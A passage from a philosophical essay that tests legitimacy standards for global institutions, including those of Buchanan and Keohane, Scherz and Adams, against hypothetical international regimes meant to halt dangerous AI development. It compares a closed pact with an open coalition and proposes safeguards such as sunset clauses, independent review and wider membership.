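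Critics can therefore argue that the Complex Standard sets the bar too low:

1. The more an institution claims a right to do, the more it should have to show.
2. The Complex Standard establishes a fairly modest right. An institution that passes may make rules and attach costs to breaking them, and other people have reasons to comply or at least not to interfere.
3. A modest right is enough for most global institutions because they don't coerce anyone.
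4. A suppression regime also claims the right to force outsiders to stop and to exclude rivals.
5. It could therefore pass the test and still lack the rights it most needs.

*Legitimacy as the right to function* (Hilbrich 2021) gives a similar reason for using a weaker concept. Many global institutions govern without coercing people or creating moral obligations, so traditional concepts of legitimacy don't fit them. That is a good reason to judge a standards body differently from a state, but it doesn't apply to an institution whose main activity is coercion.

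The best reply starts from the word "generally". Buchanan and Keohane's examples include the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise war, and they later applied their standard to it. They also doubt that the strong idea of legitimacy is the only suitable one, even for states. The same criteria become harder to meet as an institution becomes more coercive. For example, a body that bombs data centres has to take much more care to avoid violating people's right to physical security than one that only publishes advice.

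This reply shows that the standard can apply to coercive institutions, but not that passing it is enough. Nearly every state has joined the UN and, by joining, agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but a country that stayed out of an AI regime would have made no such agreement. Applying the existing criteria more strictly wouldn't give that country a vote, either. Buchanan and Keohane's own 2004 scheme for preventive force also required much more specific safeguards. The Complex Standard is therefore best treated as a minimum for a suppression regime. Failing it would count heavily against the regime, but passing it wouldn't settle whether the regime could use force against people who never joined.

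### Scherz's graded standards

Scherz has worked out in some detail how a standard could become stricter as an institution becomes more powerful. She starts from two kinds of autonomy. People have personal autonomy when they can shape their own lives, and political autonomy when they share control, as equals, over the rules they live under. Institutions that make rules can protect both kinds or threaten both. She measures their power to do so in four dimensions:

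- Scope is the range of issues on which an institution can make rules.
- Domain sensitivity is how much those issues matter to people's lives. Rules about marriage are more sensitive than rules about which side of the road to drive on.
- Applicability is whether the rules bind people directly or only once states have put them into national law, which gives voters at home some control.
- Impact is what the rules actually do to people, including side effects and effects outside the institution's jurisdiction.

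Scherz looks at an institution's actual power rather than the power set out in its official documents. She treats an institution's recommendations as directly applicable if a state would find it almost impossible to disregard them.

An institution belongs at the low level only if it has minimal power in all four dimensions. Her example is the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and other technical matters. An institution reaches the high level if its rules apply directly and it has a lot of power in at least one other dimension, as the European Union does. A large middle group has rules that reach people through states. She discusses the World Bank, the WTO and the IMF in this group.

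| Level | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Respect them, by not violating them | Ongoing consent of democratic states | None |
| Medium | Promote them, by making a credible effort to keep its rules from undermining them | A court or similar procedure for contesting rules and actions | Consultation |
| High | Protect them, by enforcing them where member states fail to | Representation through democratic states | Rights for both individuals and states to take part in decisions |

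A high-level institution must also meet the requirements for the lower levels. Institutions at every level must provide comparative benefit and enough transparency for third parties to assess them. Scherz treats democratic consent as an indicator of legitimacy rather than a necessary condition, so it would be a warning sign if few democracies approved of an institution.

The duty to promote human rights goes further than minimal moral acceptability. It would require a medium-level AI regime to find out in advance how a chip embargo might affect hospitals, pay attention to disadvantaged groups, and leave states able to meet their own human rights obligations. Scherz limits the duty to rights connected with the institution's purpose, because otherwise every international body would have to become a human rights organisation.

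Both test designs probably belong at the high level. They deal with only one technology, but people use it in medicine, education and many other fields, and limits on research affect how some people are allowed to spend their working lives. Raiding a data centre in Nairobi would enforce the limits directly, without going through Kenyan law. A strict enough embargo could have much the same effect if Kenya had to accept the limits to get chips it couldn't do without.

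| Requirement | Closed pact | Open coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency to third parties | Fails | Could pass if cleared reviewers could see the secrets |
| Consent of democracies | Fails | Could pass |
| Contestation and consultation | Fails | Could pass if non-members could take part |
| Enforcement of human rights against members | Fails | Very unlikely to pass |
| Democratic representation and participation | Fails | Fails if the founders hold all the votes, and is doubtful even if they share them |

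The closed pact may not belong on Scherz's scale. She distinguishes political power, which includes a demand that people comply, from brute force. If the pact kept its limits secret, outsiders would have no demand to comply with until it stopped them, so its treatment of them would look more like brute force.

The open coalition could meet the low- and medium-level requirements, but the high-level ones are much harder to meet. Suppose China jailed a researcher without a fair trial for breaking the research ban. The coalition would need a way to enforce the researcher's rights against China, one of its founders. China would almost certainly refuse to give it that power, and the United States probably would too.

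Representation is difficult for a related reason. Scherz thinks the best arrangement for a high-level institution is a voluntary association of democratic states, with representatives of both states and citizens. She says institutions with both democratic and non-democratic members need further discussion. But a regime without China couldn't expect to control Chinese projects, which are among the world's most advanced. Buchanan and Keohane could object, as they did to global democracy, that the high level requires more than any feasible AI regime could deliver.

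Scherz leaves some room for adjustment, because an institution's purpose also affects what it must do. Courts, for example, may need less accountability because they have to be impartial. The coalition could adapt its voting rules so that any new limit needs approval from both founders and a majority of its democratic members. Democracies would then control the rules that bind them, though people in China still would not.

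The founders could also make the standard easier to meet by claiming less power. If they renounced force against non-members and guaranteed them chips for civilian uses, a country could refuse to join without serious hardship. The coalition might then fall under the medium level, which requires consultation and a fair appeal but not democratic representation. It would also be less able to stop a determined holdout, so the founders would have to decide whether the extra safety from using force was worth meeting the stricter standard.

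### People subject to the rules and people affected by them

Some of the people the regime harmed would have a stronger claim to a say in it than others. Scherz distinguishes people who are subject to an institution's rules from people the rules merely affect. The institution expects its subjects to comply but asks the others only not to interfere, so subjects have a stronger claim to help make the rules. Drastic side effects still count against an institution, and her medium-level standard would let affected people contest what it does.

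A developer in Nairobi who has to stop training a model is subject to the regime. A patient who loses a diagnostic tool and a family living next to a data centre that the regime raids are only affected by it. The patient and the family could demand safety and a way to complain, but the developer could also demand a say, through Kenya's representatives, in where the limit is set.

A limited embargo that leaves other suppliers available plausibly affects foreign developers without making them subject to it. The founders could argue that it binds only their own exporters, so a foreign developer who can't buy chips is no more subject to it than a shopper is to a shop's opening hours. This argument is no longer plausible once the founders threaten to raid or bomb any project above a certain size, because they are then telling developers everywhere what they may do. The MIRI draft combines an embargo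 with such threats, so it would make developers subject to it even in countries that never signed it.

### Alternatives to a single standard

Karlsson Schaffer thinks Buchanan and Keohane never make clear to whom an institution owes its justification. He suggests that a simpler idea from Bernard Williams might be enough: anyone who exercises political power must be able to justify it to each person subject to it. The founders would then owe an explanation to the developer in Nairobi as well as to the Kenyan government. This demand is useful, and a closed pact would fail it because its founders explain nothing. But a developer who was sure that AI was harmless might reject every explanation. Unless that developer has a veto, someone needs criteria for a good enough justification, and the Complex Standard supplies some.

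Other critics doubt that one standard can suit every institution. In *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman (2018) argues that the right principle may depend on whether an institution makes laws, makes policy, implements decisions or monitors compliance, and develops five principles that vary with these functions. Applied to an AI regime, this approach might put the training limit under democratic control while keeping inspectors independent of politicians. But a suppression regime could combine all these functions. Under the MIRI draft, a single state could find a suspicious project, decide that it was dangerous and attack it. Judging each function separately might miss the danger of giving them all to one government, so people would still need a standard for the regime as a whole.

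In *Institutional Legitimacy*, Adams also rejects a single standard for political institutions, but proposes one idea of legitimacy for institutions of every kind, from golf clubs to states. A legitimate institution has a right to function without coercive interference. Institutions are presumed to have this right because they consist of people freely working together, but they lose it if they commit serious enough wrongs. An institution that coerces people must meet considerably stricter standards. At the very least, it must be necessary to achieve a morally required goal.

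Preventing human extinction is surely such a goal, but preserving the founders' lead in AI is not. Adams's view would therefore rule out the honest cartel, which would pass the integrity test. It also gives laboratories some protection, because they are institutions too. The regime could interfere with a laboratory only if the laboratory had violated people's rights or culpably risked doing so. Exceeding a training limit would justify interference only if the limit corresponded to a real danger and the developer had good reason to know that.

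Buchanan and Keohane could accept much of this, since comparative benefit already depends on whether a less harmful arrangement would do the job. They could also point out that the approach leaves a lot to settle. Adams says the right to function doesn't by itself produce concrete standards for particular institutions. Adams would also give an institution more leeway to do wrong if it is uniquely necessary for a required goal. The founders of a suppression regime would be quick to claim that leeway, and outsiders would need something like the Complex Standard's transparency requirements to test the claim.

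Defenders of fair procedures object that a regime could wrong people even if it made no mistakes. If its inspectors always set the limit where the danger began, Kenya could still complain that nobody had consulted it. Scherz describes a similar objection to Joseph Raz's account of authority, that people value democratic procedures for their fairness as well as for the decisions they produce.

In *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values*, Held and Maffettone defend a flexible version of the democratic view. They argue that democratic values are central to judging international institutions, though these institutions shouldn't mechanically copy national parliaments. Buchanan and Keohane mostly agree, since they rely on public deliberation to promote those values without a global vote.

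Defenders of the standard would still have to explain why deliberation is enough when states that lose the argument face force. If a trade body hears Kenya's arguments and rejects them, Kenya can leave, though it would lose the benefits of membership. It couldn't escape a suppression regime by leaving or by never joining, so it has a much stronger claim to a vote on the limits.

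## Whether strength on one condition can make up for failure on another

The founders of a suppression regime could admit that it treats outsiders unfairly and still call it legitimate, on the grounds that it prevents human extinction. The Complex Standard allows this argument only if strength on one condition can make up for failure on another.

### Counting principles

Buchanan and Keohane call their three substantive criteria "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The more of these criteria an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

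Rawls used the term "counting principles" for principles of rational choice that people can apply to their plans of life. Mandle's *Counting principles* (2014) explains that they rule out some plans but don't fully rank the rest. To choose among the remaining plans, people have to think through what it would be like to carry out each one.

Counting principles leave the same gap in judgments of legitimacy. Suppose critics score institutions from 0 to 3 on moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity, in that order. An institution that scores 3, 2, 2 has a stronger claim than one that scores 2, 2, 1, because it scores higher on two criteria and the same on the third. But the principles don't determine whether 3, 1, 2 is stronger than 1, 3, 2. Both total six, yet comparing totals assumes that a point of benefit is worth a point of moral acceptability, and Buchanan and Keohane assign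 no weights. They say the most difficult issues concern trade-offs between comparative benefit and the other criteria.

Buchanan and Keohane also use the idea of counting principles more loosely than Rawls did. On Mandle's account, a plan of life has to satisfy the counting principles to be rational, whereas an institution may sometimes fail one of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria and still be legitimate. Scherz is stricter, treating comparative benefit and transparency as preconditions, so success elsewhere can't make up for lacking either.

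### The exception for extraordinary circumstances

Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution might fail one or two of the three substantive criteria and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances. This might be so if:

- no alternative institution is feasible and accessible;
- the situation without any institution would be sufficiently grim;
- there is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct its fault.

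Because the institution must correct the fault, its legitimacy is a kind of provisional legitimacy. People have reason to put up with it while it improves, but lose that reason if it doesn't.

The exception does not seem to excuse an institution that provides no benefit, since nobody has a reason to tolerate the faults of an institution that does not improve a grim situation. Buchanan and Keohane also do not extend the exception to secrecy. Outsiders need information to judge whether an institution is willing to correct itself, so a secretive one would struggle to show that it qualified.

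The kind of benefit matters too. Buchanan and Keohane write that an institution that lacks integrity might still be legitimate if it provides important protections for basic human rights and the alternatives are even less acceptable. But an institution that abuses human rights can't make up for it by gradually making trade freer.

A regime that prevented extinction would protect everyone's physical security, so it could reasonably ask people to overlook some favouritism in how it enforced its rules. It couldn't reasonably ask this for the sake of its founders' profits. Neither example covers a regime that violates some people's basic rights to protect everyone's. The exception might cover such a regime if read literally, since moral acceptability is one of the three criteria. But under the same article's standard, institutions are legitimate only if they do not persist in violating the least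 controversial rights.

The two passages are consistent if the exception covers only violations the institution is already working to end, such as an embargo's unexpected effects on hospitals, and not a standing policy of accepting bystanders' deaths.

### The case for exempting a suppression regime

The founders could argue as follows:

1. Without a regime, there is a serious chance that someone will build an AI system that kills everyone.
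2. The regime would make this much less likely.
3. No other feasible arrangement could do so in time.
4. The regime's faults amount to failing at most two of the substantive criteria.
5. Its founders have the resources and the will to correct those faults.
6. The regime is therefore legitimate despite them.

Even a 10% chance of extinction would be grim, but experts disagree about whether the chance is that high. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents thought it less likely. Founders who declared an emergency would have to choose which experts to believe, and they would have commercial and military interests in that choice.

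Under the MIRI draft, the two founders and the head of the technical body, whom they appoint and can dismiss, would make most of these judgments. Either founder can stop that official's emergency changes from lasting beyond thirty days, which is a sensible check on a hasty official but not on founders who agree. A scientific panel drawn largely from other countries would be a more credible judge of whether there was an emergency.

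A closed pact would leave its founders' own projects running, so it is doubtful that it would make catastrophe much less likely. An open coalition has a better claim to reduce the risk, but it would have to keep showing that it does, perhaps for decades, since Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last that long. A shortage of time could excuse the founders for not consulting Kenya in the first few months, but it would be a poor excuse in the tenth year.

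### Emergencies of the founders' own making

The claim that nothing else could work in time raises the question of why. International law has a similar exception, the plea of necessity, with a restriction that Buchanan and Keohane's version lacks. According to *Necessity (as a defence)*, an entry in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook on the law of war, the plea traditionally applies when breaking an international obligation is a state's only means of protecting an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.

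Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the precise conditions for a plea of necessity. A state can't use the plea if it contributed to the emergency, or if its action seriously impaired an essential interest of the state it wronged.

Washington and Beijing would have trouble with the rule about contributing to the emergency. Their companies do most of the world's frontier AI development, and both governments have encouraged them. If the same rule applied to legitimacy, the two founders might not be able to cite the emergency at all, while Brazil could.

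That would be too strict when everyone's life is at stake. A captain who recklessly sails into a storm may still have to throw other people's cargo overboard to save the crew, but he should also turn the ship around and pay for the cargo. By the same reasoning, the founders should halt their own dangerous projects before they coerce anyone else, and should compensate outsiders who lose harmless ones. An open coalition's founders would already have accepted the limits they enforce, whereas a closed pact's founders would be stopping outsiders' projects while continuing their own dangerous ones.

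The founders' choices may also explain why no alternative is available. If they never offered other states a vote, they can't know that those states would have refused to cooperate. Published offers, with enough time to answer them, would be much better evidence than the founders' word. If India and Brazil rejected fair terms while a dangerous project was close to completion, the founders could argue seriously that they had no alternative left.

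The ICRC adds that the law of armed conflict leaves almost no room for a plea of necessity, because that law is meant for emergencies. The same could be said of basic rights, which would protect people very little if governments could set them aside whenever the danger was great.

### What would show a will to correct

The founders would have plenty of resources to correct the regime's faults, but outsiders would have more reason to doubt their willingness to do so. The founders could promise reform without intending it, so a commitment that took effect even if they later changed their minds would be better evidence that they were willing.

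The MIRI draft contains few commitments of this kind. Its technical body may test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits need revising, and these tests could show that a threshold was too strict. But either founder could veto any revision, and the agreement has no end date.

Scher and colleagues suggest when governments might lift the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. There would also need to be strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. These suggestions are in the commentary, though, and no article requires the council to lift any restrictions once the conditions are met.

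The argument for an exemption therefore fails for a closed pact, which leaves most of the danger in place and gives outsiders no way to check whether it is willing to reform. It could succeed for an open coalition, but only for a limited time and only for faults the coalition was visibly correcting.

### Regimes formed in haste

Founders might also say that they had no time to agree on what legitimacy required. Maffettone and Ulas, who think that how the criteria are settled should vary with the political context, take this kind of claim seriously. They discuss three features of the context, each with its own case.

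Criticality means that people recognise a severe, imminent danger. In 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) exceeded its mandate during the outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. It publicly shamed governments that ignored its guidance and, from April, warned travellers away from affected parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada. Fewer than 1,000 people died, and in 2005 states wrote the WHO's emergency powers into international health regulations. Maffettone and Ulas think the WHO had acted legitimately even before then, because governments recognised the emergency and accepted its lead. A credible complaint of discrimination would have been a reason for a fuller discussion afterwards.

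They contrast SARS with climate change, where political disagreement about the danger means that nobody can take acceptance for granted. AI is closer to climate change in this respect. They also warn that acceptance doesn't count if an institution created the sense of emergency in order to gain power, and they give four reasons for thinking the WHO didn't:

- Scientists could confirm to some extent that the disease was a threat, whereas nobody can yet measure the chance that a model trained above a certain limit will escape control.
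- The WHO is mainly a technical body, but the founders of an AI regime would be competing in the technology they restricted.
- The WHO has little power over states, but the regime could cut off their chips.
- Governments had their own experts to check the WHO's claims, but a long ban on AI research would leave them with fewer and fewer people who could check the regime's.

Maffettone and Ulas use the euro to illustrate "institutional time point", which is whether an institution already exists. The founding governments had no shared understanding of what the currency union was for, and only a few countries held referendums. Maffettone and Ulas think a broader and more demanding process should have come first, even if the euro had never been created as a result. After the 2008 financial crisis, countries such as Greece got loans only in return for painful cuts. Their citizens had good reason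 to feel unjustly treated, but a breakup could have caused bank runs and defaults. Maffettone and Ulas therefore think general acquiescence can be enough for an existing currency union, though it wouldn't have been enough to create one.

Founders of an AI regime who skipped consultation could later point to the danger of dismantling it and ask for the more lenient treatment that existing institutions receive. Maffettone and Ulas admit that their view creates this temptation, but they compare it to insurance, which can be worth having despite moral hazard. But insurers don't pay people who burn down their own houses, and founders who deliberately avoided consultation should likewise get no credit for the danger of dismantling their regime.

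The motivational landscape is how much people care about the institution. Hardly anyone has heard of the Bank for International Settlements, which helps central banks cooperate. According to Maffettone and Ulas, a small group of officials, experts and activists will inevitably settle what makes it legitimate. The group still must not violate everyone else's basic rights, and its conclusions don't count if governments keep people ignorant in order to exclude them.

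AI attracts much wider interest. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met, so the founders couldn't plausibly claim that only specialists cared. A closed pact would also deliberately keep the public uninformed, and the silence of people who had never heard of it wouldn't show that they accepted it.

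For a new regime formed in an emergency, the first two considerations conflict. The SARS case concerns an institution that already existed, and when Maffettone and Ulas recommend thorough consultation for new institutions, they assume there is no emergency. They don't say how the features of a situation interact. A reasonable answer is to let the founders act first but require them to hold the consultation they skipped by a fixed date. Until then, the regime's age shouldn't count in its favour.

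### Scoring the two designs

The table applies all five parts of the standard, and then the exception, to the two designs.

| Condition | Closed pact | Open coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | Doubtful: it could use gentle methods, but secrecy would make harm to bystanders hard to correct | Could pass: victims could complain publicly, but it would have to rule out strikes likely to kill bystanders |
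| Comparative benefit | Weak: it may be better than no regime, but it leaves the founders' dangerous projects running | Could pass: it restrains founders and outsiders, if the founders can get it started |
| Institutional integrity | Fails if it claims to protect everyone, because the founders exempt themselves | Could pass: the founders obey their own limits, but they might still shield their allies |
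| Broad accountability | Fails: outsiders can't challenge rules they haven't seen | Partly passes: outsiders can challenge published rules, but the founders may ignore them |
| Democratic consent | Fails: it has one democracy at most, whose voters don't know about it | Could pass: democracies may join, but an embargo might leave them little choice |
| Extraordinary circumstances | Doesn't qualify: most of the danger remains, and nobody outside can check its will to reform | Might qualify temporarily: the founders have halted, but they still have to show that they will correct its faults |

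The coalition does at least as well as the pact in every row, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much weight each condition gets. If outsiders became by far the greater danger and the pact were much better at stopping them, the pact would do better on comparative benefit, and the counting principles could no longer rank the two designs. But that advantage wouldn't make the pact legitimate, because it would still be too secretive for outsiders to judge whether it deserved the exception.

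### Sunset clauses, independent review and wider membership

A sunset clause, which makes a power expire unless someone renews it, matters a great deal in a council of two that decides by consensus. Suppose the regime no longer needs its power to embargo outsiders, and each founder independently has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of admitting this. Without a sunset clause, both must agree to end the power, so the chance that it ends is 9%. A sunset clause raises that chance to 51%, because the power then ends unless both agree to renew it.

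The clause also makes it easier to end an embargo the world still needs. If each founder has a 5% chance of wrongly voting to end it, the embargo ends about 10% of the time under a sunset clause, compared with 0.25% without one. That is a serious risk if the embargo is preventing extinction. An independent panel could therefore be allowed to extend the embargo for six months while the founders negotiate. The clause should also cover only powers over outsiders, so that the founders' own training limits stay in force if talks fail.

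Independent review would help the coalition most on the conditions where it is weakest, because the founders would no longer be the only judges of whether an emergency existed or whether they had corrected the regime's faults. To have much effect, the reviewers would need access to secret evidence, the right to publish their conclusions, and terms of office that the founders couldn't cut short. If they found that the regime had ignored a serious fault, it should lose the power to enforce the rule in question until it fixed the problem.

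A duty to widen membership would let two powers start quickly without keeping control indefinitely. The MIRI draft sets no timetable for widening membership. A binding duty could give any state that accepted inspections the right to join within 90 days, and non-founding members a share of the votes within two years. If the founders turned away a qualified state, they would lose the right to embargo it. Consent would then be better evidence of support, because states would be joining a body they could help to run.

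An open coalition with all three safeguards could earn provisional legitimacy at the start and a stronger claim as it met each deadline. The safeguards would do little for a pact that stayed closed, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a secret power had expired and couldn't rely on reviewers who weren't allowed to publish. A duty to admit new members would turn the pact into an open coalition.

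None of these safeguards could help someone the regime killed before the first review. While its standing is provisional, a regime should therefore rely on measures it can later reverse.
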